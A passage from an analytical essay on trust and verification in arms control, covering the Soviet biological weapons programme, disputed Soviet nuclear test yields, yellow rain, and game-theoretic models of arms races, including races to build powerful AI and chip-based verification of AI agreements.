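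The Soviets also had good reason to expect they wouldn't be caught. The treaty had no inspectors, and fermenters that make vaccines can also make anthrax. Even inside the programme, few people knew everything. At one virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff held the clearance that covered offensive work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed people downwind. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were damaging the treaty and détente. The West had no insider's account of the new programme until Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989.

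The Politburo papers support this explanation better than any other. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing how to get rid of its biological stocks and bomb-filling lines because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It planned to destroy what inspectors would most easily recognise, and advanced research continued.

Misperception probably explains only a little of the decision to cheat, and more of how easily the programme's supporters got their way. Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's announcement an important factor, but his closing list of six reasons for the decision includes it only as something scientists told the Politburo to get funding. The argument was useful because a general who doubted the value of germ weapons would find it hard to refuse them if he believed the Americans had them.

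If Soviet leaders had known for certain that the Americans had stopped, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could no longer have argued that the other side was cheating. But they could have argued that a secret weapon is more useful against a country that has given up its own and isn't preparing for an attack. Leitenberg lists this one-sided advantage among the possible motives. If it was the motive, then in terms of the games described earlier, the Soviet Union valued racing alone above joint restraint (T > R), and no proof of American honesty would have kept it to the treaty. One person could hardly have acted on both fear that the Americans were cheating and confidence that they had stopped, but different officials could have supported the programme for different reasons. The files from 1969 to 1971 might show which reasons mattered.

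### The Trilateral Process

After Pasechnik defected, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They kept the matter quiet, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and ordered it closed. More defectors then reported that the programme was continuing.

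In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in Moscow on what became the Trilateral Process. According to the text posted by FAS, Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia also agreed to unlimited visits to its non-military sites at any time. Visits to military sites would be reciprocal and include unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings, but a working group still had to settle the terms.

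British and American experts visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a British government answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament. An earlier answer, in Hansard (1994), gives the total as five sites, all non-military, and includes a visit in November 1992. Russian experts visited three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994.

The visits confirmed what the Americans and British already believed about the Soviet programme. They didn't settle whether it had ended, because the visitors never reached the military laboratories, which mattered most by then. David Franz, an American who took part, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the heads of many Russian institutes would not admit having done anything wrong. His side had tried to make them confess, and he came to think that bringing more scientists and talking more about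 the science would have worked better.

The Russian government didn't treat its own visits as clearing the United States, and it asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Its negotiators insisted on settling definitions and "rules of the road" before anyone entered a Russian military site, and said the lack of such rules had led the Americans and British to make false accusations. Franz remembered bargaining in Moscow in 1994 over how many laboratories each side could see, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up.

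Russia's demand for reciprocity was reasonable if its officers really did suspect the Americans, because visits to American sites were a way to find out. The demand also gave Russia a way to stall, since it could withhold access to its laboratories until the Americans granted something they were likely to refuse. Leitenberg thinks the Russian military was stalling. Its refusal to open the laboratories fits that view, although a complying state with secrets to protect might have bargained in much the same way. The talks ended in 1996. By then Yeltsin had lost interest, and the officials who had run the Soviet programme had kept their posts, despite his promise to dismiss them.

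Neither government has given the other much reason for confidence since. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, and in 2016 its three military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the treaty. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) describes how, weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. In one, Americans had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet. The Pentagon said that the work was defensive and legal, but the United States had left it out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure each other. In a joint statement published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Russia and China have since complained about more than 200 American biological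 laboratories abroad.

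## Soviet nuclear tests and false alarms of treaty violations

During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a limit on underground nuclear tests. The accusations seem to have been mistaken, and arose largely because the US method of measuring Soviet explosions overestimated their size. By contrast, the West took years to prove that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban on biological weapons.

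### Measuring an explosion from abroad

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure after hearing overnight that the defence secretary insisted on 150. Designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit (FAS).

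Seismic stations all over the world could detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but its yield was hard to measure. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior by compressing the rock, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of the wave at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude, written mb. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means a wave ten times as high.

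A second formula turns the magnitude into a yield. Analysts can derive it only from explosions whose yield they already know, and the Americans had derived theirs from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

### The same magnitude in Nevada and Kazakhstan

The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath the American site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, explained in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the hot rock absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the cold rock transmits it strongly. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore has a higher seismic magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada, and the formula for estimating yield from Nevada tests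 overstates its yield.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published relation for each site, with the yield Y in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Hansen (1989) lists a magnitude of 6.1 for a Soviet test on 14 September 1988. The Nevada relation gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, a yield of about 491 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk relation gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, a yield of about 158 kilotons. The same magnitude therefore implies a gross violation under the first relation and a test roughly at the limit under the second.

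Both figures need an uncertainty range. In the 1980s, US officials usually claimed accuracy within a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. Most seismologists thought newer methods could reduce this to a factor of 1.5.

| Formula applied to mb 6.1 | Best estimate (kt) | Range, factor of 2 | Range, factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, no correction | 491 | 246–983 | 328–737 |
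| Nevada, magnitude reduced by 0.2 | 278 | 139–556 | 185–417 |
| Semipalatinsk | 158 | 79–317 | 106–238 |

Without a correction, even the wider range lies entirely above 150 kilotons. An analyst who reported that range would seem cautious but would still be wrong, because it allows for scatter in the measurements but not for the error from using a formula derived at a different test site.

Yield estimates vary even with the right formula. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used recordings of the same test from four stations within 750 kilometres. It estimated the yield at 118 kilotons from Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock deeper down. If that estimate is right, the Semipalatinsk relation overestimated this test's yield by about a third, and the uncorrected Nevada relation gave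 more than four times the true yield.

### A cautious correction

The Semipalatinsk relation dates from 1992, but American analysts in the 1970s already had warnings that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island in 1965, the formula gave 300 kilotons. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), Evernden, a government geophysicist, recalls that studies inside the Defense Department had demonstrated the problem by the early 1970s.

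When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that its formula needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine write that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

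The panel had in effect put a worst-case estimate into the formula. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes, although two independent methods pointed to a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The government kept its exact formula secret, but with the published Nevada relation and a correction of 0.2, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to be about 264 kilotons. Policymakers could reasonably take such a figure for the most likely yield, although the panel had deliberately leaned towards a high one.

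Critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accuses the Carter administration of changing its assumptions to make Soviet violations disappear, and adds that within a year the Soviets were testing at levels that again seemed to be about twice the limit. The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests did rise after 1976, from about 5.8 to 6.2. The Soviets might have learned of the new American formula and exploited it, or they might have started well below the limit and worked up to it. The timing alone can't show which happened, but the physical case for a correction depends on the properties of the rock, not on anyone's motives.

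### "Likely" violations

The Reagan administration told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. One of its witnesses that year testified that a test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might be as large as 300 or as small as 75. That fairly described a factor-of-two range, but he also warned that the Soviets could occasionally carry out militarily useful tests of 300 to 450 kilotons. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than a 1-in-40 chance of registering as 150 or lower, and about the same chance of registering above 600. A government that plans to cheat cannot control whether the estimate will be too high or too low, and it takes that risk again with every test.

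In June 1988 General William Burns, director of the US arms control agency, said the aim was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. "Right now we don't have that," he told a House committee, and he gave this lack of proof as his reason for calling a violation likely.

Seismologists disagreed in public about whether Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200, for which the best estimate of yield could be above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. If a country tests right at the limit, the yield estimates for about half of those tests will be slightly too high. Statistical studies concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs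 nuclear weapons and so had an interest in continued testing, was among the first to do such a study.

The dissenters could not rule out that the Soviets had slightly exceeded the limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large Soviet tests. Random scatter is unlikely to explain the excess, because averaging reduces it, and they put the remaining error at 5 to 10 kilotons. They suggested that the tests might have been slightly too large, or that the correction was still slightly too small. Raising it to 0.5 in their formula would lower the average to about 152 kilotons. Without a Soviet explosion of known yield, nobody could tell which was true, but neither explanation supported claims that the Soviets were testing at twice the limit.

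The treaty had a remedy that went unused for over a decade. On ratification, each country was to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have let analysts calibrate their formulas. Senators who doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests delayed ratification, which also delayed the data that would have improved the measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment noted, however, that the treaty gave the Americans no independent way to check the yields the Soviets reported, so a cheater could have supplied false ones.

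Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute over measurement was mostly a cover for a dispute over whether to stop testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban, so he was not neutral. But officials on the other side said similar things. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed time spent on methods that were useless for a complete ban, because it made one easier to resist.

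### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed that the estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

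In August and September 1988, each country let the other observe and measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the American test. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which, taken literally, meant that the United States had broken the treaty. American officials said that the true yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, of the kind the Americans had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

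The American reading of 155 to 163 was acceptable, since it was well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But US officials knew what device they had exploded, and they readily allowed for measurement error in their own test after being slow to do so for Soviet tests.

The Soviet test followed on 14 September. This was the explosion in the worked example above, and Priestley and colleagues estimated its yield at 118 kilotons. The US government refused to publish the test's yield or the yields the Soviets had supplied for five earlier tests, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said the Soviets had proposed releasing the data. Outside seismologists therefore couldn't use the best calibration data.

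In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* describes an experiment that scientists from both countries later ran in Nevada. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with Soviet yields and found that Lg waves could provide very accurate estimates. More recently, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) presented a new relation that fitted yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. The Soviets and Russians supplied these yields, but they would have found it hard to invent figures that agreed with foreign recordings made years earlier.

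The joint experiment showed that each government would let the other measure a nuclear explosion on its soil, which gave negotiators a practical model. It did not show that CORRTEX was better than seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that year that seismic methods could match CORRTEX once analysts had calibrated the site. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because the second hole must be dug beforehand.

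The experiment also satisfied a condition that the Reagan administration had set. In June 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules, which included seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force in December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success for the ratification. The experiment was probably necessary, given what the administration had demanded, but relations between the two countries had also improved greatly by then. The US government never plainly withdrew its accusation. Its February 1990 report dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

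The United States kept to the limit throughout the dispute, while telling Congress that the Soviets were probably cheating. One reason is that Soviet cheating would have done it little harm. Both countries had been free to test large warheads until 1976, and the Americans assumed that the Soviets had already collected the data they needed. In the games described earlier, S was close to P, so the trust threshold was low. The United States also had little to gain by racing alone, because very large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas.

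The alarm may have done more harm to the next planned agreement, a complete test ban. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but the Reagan administration declined. The administration had other reasons to oppose a complete ban, so accurate yield estimates would probably not have changed its mind, but they would have taken away an argument that worried senators.

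### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

By 1997 Russia had stopped testing and had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. On 16 August stations in northern Europe recorded a small tremor near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. Analysts at the treaty's prototype data centre in Virginia first thought that the tremor could have come from land and that its signals resembled an explosion's (Ringdal, 1997, *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*). On 28 August the *Washington Times* reported that some US officials suspected a small nuclear test (Cerniello, *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site*). Russia said the tremor was an earthquake.

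Seismologists already had good reason to agree. Richards and Kim (1997) write that within days, seismologists had traced the tremor to the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site, where it could only have been an earthquake. The signal also looked like an earthquake's. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces mostly P waves, but in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, or S waves. University seismologists faxed each other records of the tremor and of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the area. One of them wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent* that the tremor had a large S wave, like the earlier earthquakes.

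They reached this answer using public records from several countries, without visiting the site or relying on Russia's word. Unlike the analysts of 1976, they could compare the tremor with known events from the same region.

The government took much longer. At the end of August, spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments still described "explosive characteristics", and in late September other officials called the case unresolved. That month Nilsen (1997) reported that, according to an Air Force study, the tremor was most likely a small earthquake about 130 kilometres from the test sites. The CIA announced in early November that the tremor was not a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the agency had not determined whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

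According to an account published by FAS, the delay occurred because many policymakers had no independent source of technical advice, and because senior officials found it difficult to say that an accusation was false once it had gone up the chain of command. The first analysis was a reasonable guess, and the trouble began when officials passed it on before anyone had checked it.

### Yellow rain

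In the "yellow rain" case, investigators relied on refugees' accounts and on samples that people had carried out of war zones. They had no worldwide network of instruments to consult.

In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi. If the accusation was true, the Soviets were helping to wage war with weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died, and an American laboratory had reported finding mycotoxins in a few samples. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, treats the accusation as a lesson in how not to judge compliance with arms control.

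The Soviets denied the charge, but the Reagan administration included it in its first report to Congress on Soviet violations, in 1984, and repeated it as late as 1987. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) records this and declares that the story has collapsed.

By then most of the physical evidence weighed against the accusation. The yellow spots contained large amounts of pollen, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues identified them as the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in swarms. British and US Army chemists tested many more samples and could not confirm the early findings of toxins. American investigators who re-interviewed the witnesses had trouble confirming their stories. UN experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion.

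The bee droppings explain the yellow spots well, but not every illness and death that refugees reported. Riot-control agents, ordinary weapons or disease may have caused some of them. The US government has never withdrawn its charge, and a minority of researchers still think some toxin attacks took place. Better chemical analysis could identify what was in a sample, but it couldn't establish what had happened in a village that no investigator had reached in time.

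American officials were right to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, as it was doing so in its own laboratories. The evidence for their public accusation was much weaker, but the correct general suspicion probably made the accusation easier to believe.

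## What formal models say about trust and information in a race

The trust threshold takes a state's belief about its rival as given. Economists and political scientists have modelled where such beliefs come from and what happens when promises, signals or inspections change them. Their models differ on whether knowing more makes states safer, mainly because some concern what a rival wants, some how capable it is, and some whether it is cheating.

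### Why rivals don't simply tell each other

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war destroys wealth they could have divided. In its example, two states bargain over $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. But if both are certain they would win, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

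Rational states with the same information should agree about who would win, so their estimates can differ only if each knows something the other doesn't. Fearon mainly asks why they don't share that information.

In his model, state A makes a demand, and state B accepts it or fights. A does not know how costly B would find a war. Suppose a war would give each side an even chance of winning $100 and would cost A $20 and B either $10 or $30. B will settle for $40 if its costs are low and $20 if they are high. A can safely demand $60, or it can demand $80 and fight if B refuses. Demanding $80 gives A a higher expected payoff if A thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B's costs are high. At 70%, A demands $80 and accepts a 30% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

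B might try to prevent this by announcing that its costs are low. But a B with high costs would make the same announcement, because it would gain $20 if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing and makes the same demand whatever B says. Fearon proves this for announcements that cost nothing, known as cheap talk, as long as A doesn't choose among its demands at random.

Khrushchev's boasts about missiles fit this incentive to exaggerate, but states can also gain by hiding their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was weak. Japan had a reason not to correct this belief, since a state that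 reveals its plans may lose the advantage they give it. Fearon admits that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment.

Actions that an irresolute state might not dare to take, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing than words. But mobilising convinces the other side because it creates a real risk of war, so a costly signal of this kind can make war more likely.

Fearon's result about cheap talk depends on a state wanting its rival to believe the same thing whatever the truth is. A party to a restraint agreement is in this position when its rival asks whether it is complying, because compliant and cheating states will both say yes.

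### Signals that a hostile state would not send

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines how states can overcome this problem. He defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other side preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. A benign state prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and a hostile state prefers the reverse. Each state knows only its own type. Kydd's main result is that two benign states can reassure each other if benign states are more willing than hostile ones to take risks for joint cooperation.

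Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs for a two-round version. In the second round, a benign state gets 2 from joint restraint, 1 from racing alone, 0 if both race and −1 if it alone holds back. A hostile state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 1 from joint restraint and 2 from racing alone. The first round is the same game at lower stakes, and each state sees the other's choice before the second begins.

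In a single round, a benign state would need trust of at least 0.5 to hold back. Suppose instead that there are two rounds, the first with half the stakes of the second, and that trust is only 0.2. Each side will take restraint in the first round as proof that the other is benign, and will treat a first-round racer as hostile.

A benign state that holds back has a 20% chance of meeting another benign state, in which case it earns 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. It has an 80% chance of meeting a hostile state and losing 0.5, after which it races to protect itself. On average, holding back is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. Racing from the start is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the benign state holds back.

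A hostile state that races from the start has a 20% chance of exploiting a benign one for a gain of 1, so its expected gain is 0.2. If it instead pretended to be benign and waited for the larger gain in the second round, it would gain 2.5 against a benign state and lose 0.5 against a hostile one, for an expected gain of 0.1. The hostile state therefore doesn't pretend, so two benign states that have both held back can raise their trust in each other from 0.2 to 1.

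The same calculation at other stakes shows how the signal can fail:

| First-round stakes | Benign state holds back | Benign state races | Hostile state holds back | Hostile state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

When the stakes are 0.2, a hostile state also does better by holding back, so restraint doesn't show whether a state is hostile or benign. A benign state is too afraid to hold back when the stakes are 0.8.

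Kydd argues that suitable stakes exist however little the two sides trust each other. This is true with these payoffs, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow as trust falls. If trust is t, the stakes must lie between 2t and 2t/(1−2t), which is 0.4 to 0.67 when trust is 0.2 but only 0.1 to 0.11 when trust is 0.05. A government would need to know its rival's fears and payoffs very precisely to choose stakes within that range. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, have long objected that workable signals of this kind rarely exist in practice.

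Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and they remained quite uncertain even after the most credible signals. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in theory smaller stakes should have been enough to overcome it.

A costly signal must also require a bigger sacrifice from a cheating state than from an honest one. The United States destroyed its biological weapons in the years after renouncing them in 1969, but anyone who believed that it had moved its weapons work elsewhere would have seen the destruction as a small sacrifice. Closing a known AI data centre would reassure a rival only if the owner could not do the same training elsewhere.

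Kydd assumes that each side sees correctly what the other did in the first round, and concludes that tragic conflicts between benign states are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky instead study a repeated game in which each side can misread what the other did. They find that such conflicts can remain common even when the chance of a mistake becomes tiny.

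Rivals can eventually return to cooperation after a mistake if both see the same misleading evidence. If only one side sees it, that side may retaliate for something the other doesn't know it appeared to do, and the conflict can become permanent. Sharing evidence can therefore help an agreement survive even if the evidence is sometimes wrong.

### How a small doubt can unravel restraint

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed that restraint can collapse even if each side is almost certain that the other prefers it. In their model, two states decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own cost of doing so but not its rival's. Each state almost certainly prefers that neither side arm, but there is a small chance that its cost is so low that it will arm whatever its rival does.

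Suppose a state's cost of racing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it races alone, it gains 0.05 minus that cost. If only its rival races, it loses 1.2. If both race, it loses only its cost. The 5% of possible states with costs below 0.05 will race whatever their rival does. The other 95% prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

A state that expects a 5% chance of facing one of these committed racers gains 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2, or 0.1075, from racing. So states with costs of up to 0.1075 race too. The chance of facing a racer is now almost 11%, which makes racing worthwhile for states with costs of up to 0.17. This threshold then rises to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.44. After nine steps every state races, which is the only equilibrium.

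If a state loses only 0.8 when left behind, and the share of committed racers is still 5%, the same chain stops with 20% of states racing and the rest holding back.

The unravelling also requires a full range of states between the committed racers and the most peaceful. In the simpler game used by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, every state is either normal or bad. A 5% chance of a bad rival does no harm there if normal states can tolerate a 12.5% chance, as they can with the payoffs in the first example of a trust threshold. Real officials may not reason through nine steps, but they might reach the same result faster by planning for the worst case.

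Baliga and Sjöström then let the two states talk first. If committed racers are rare enough, the talks can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, although nothing makes either side tell the truth. Cheap talk failed in Fearon's game because B always wanted to seem tough, but in the arms race most states want their rival to know that they would rather hold back. Committed racers must be rare because they will also want to sound peaceful. Talks can also achieve nothing if each side expects to be ignored, because neither then has a reason to say anything useful.

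Four years later, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström asked when a state gains by keeping others guessing about its weapons. In their model, a small power can refuse inspectors, and a big power must decide whether to attack without knowing if the small power has weapons of mass destruction. If doubt is enough to deter an attack, the small power has less reason to build the weapons, so ambiguity can reduce proliferation. This works only if some armed states refuse inspectors too. Otherwise, the big power could infer from a refusal that there was nothing to find. Ambiguity can also lead to a war over weapons that don't exist, as in Iraq in 2003.

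A party to a restraint agreement has much less to gain from ambiguity. Its rival has promised to hold back only if that party does too, so the doubt that might deter an attack could also convince the rival that the party is cheating.

### When knowing a rival's capability adds danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race already under way between several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that affects everyone.

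A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe success depends on a parameter called enmity. If enmity is 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and if enmity is 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, choosing a safety level above 0.3 would let the other team win by abandoning nearly all precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At the same enmity, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

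When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones are more careful. A team taking large risks therefore wins only if its opponent is even weaker, which becomes rare as the range of possible capabilities widens. Close races also become rarer, but more slowly.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
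|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The last row is a counterexample to the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters less relative to risk-taking. Ignorance is always safest in their model, but there it means that teams don't know even their own capability. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A leading developer that tests its own systems knows much more about its capability.

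The result also depends on the assumptions that the highest score always wins and that no team can drop out or make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping capabilities secret when enmity is high, but they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

### Close rivals, distant rivals and decisive races

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but lets luck affect who wins. The paper uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory. If decisiveness is zero, each of two states has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state's chance of winning is 55% if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 20.

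More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know neither side's capability and for states that know only their own. When states know both capabilities, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one settled by luck, and they use simulations for the cases in between.

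Disclosure has two opposing effects in their model. If it shows that the states are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning by taking risks, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If it shows that they are close, both cut back on safety. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In one simulation with high enmity, disclosure made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Near-equal rivals become much more careful as luck plays a larger part, because cutting corners then gives neither much advantage.

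They illustrate the danger of a close, public race with Sputnik. Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet launch showed that the United States was behind. The Americans were close, and after one failed attempt they launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

Their example of the opposite effect is the missile gap. They argue that the United States built over 1,000 missiles by 1965 because it wrongly thought it was far behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. But most of that buildup came after American officials had learned they were not far behind. The model is also about how much a state neglects safety, which the number of missiles doesn't measure.

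The atomic bomb is a better example of growing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year's work would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States put far more money into the project. Even in this case, the country's entry into the war would also have increased spending.

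In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes less care, because its precautions partly benefit its rival. This version seems closer to AI, where a system doesn't have to be the most advanced to be dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information would play a different role if states could make agreements, because each could then base its behaviour on the other's. Their warning about disclosure therefore applies to states that are already racing, and doesn't show that disclosure would endanger a working agreement.

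### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chips had been used for, or block uses that broke agreed rules. They model two states that have accepted such an arrangement and must decide whether to cheat in secret. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, both start racing.

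Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Let V be the value of winning a race, D the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

V × (1−D) × w < 1.

In their example, V is 1.5 and D is 10%, and the agreement is stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. That chance is about 50% if the other side notices at once, and it rises the longer the cheating stays hidden. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit drops to 56%, and if it is worth 3, even instant detection isn't enough to keep the agreement stable.

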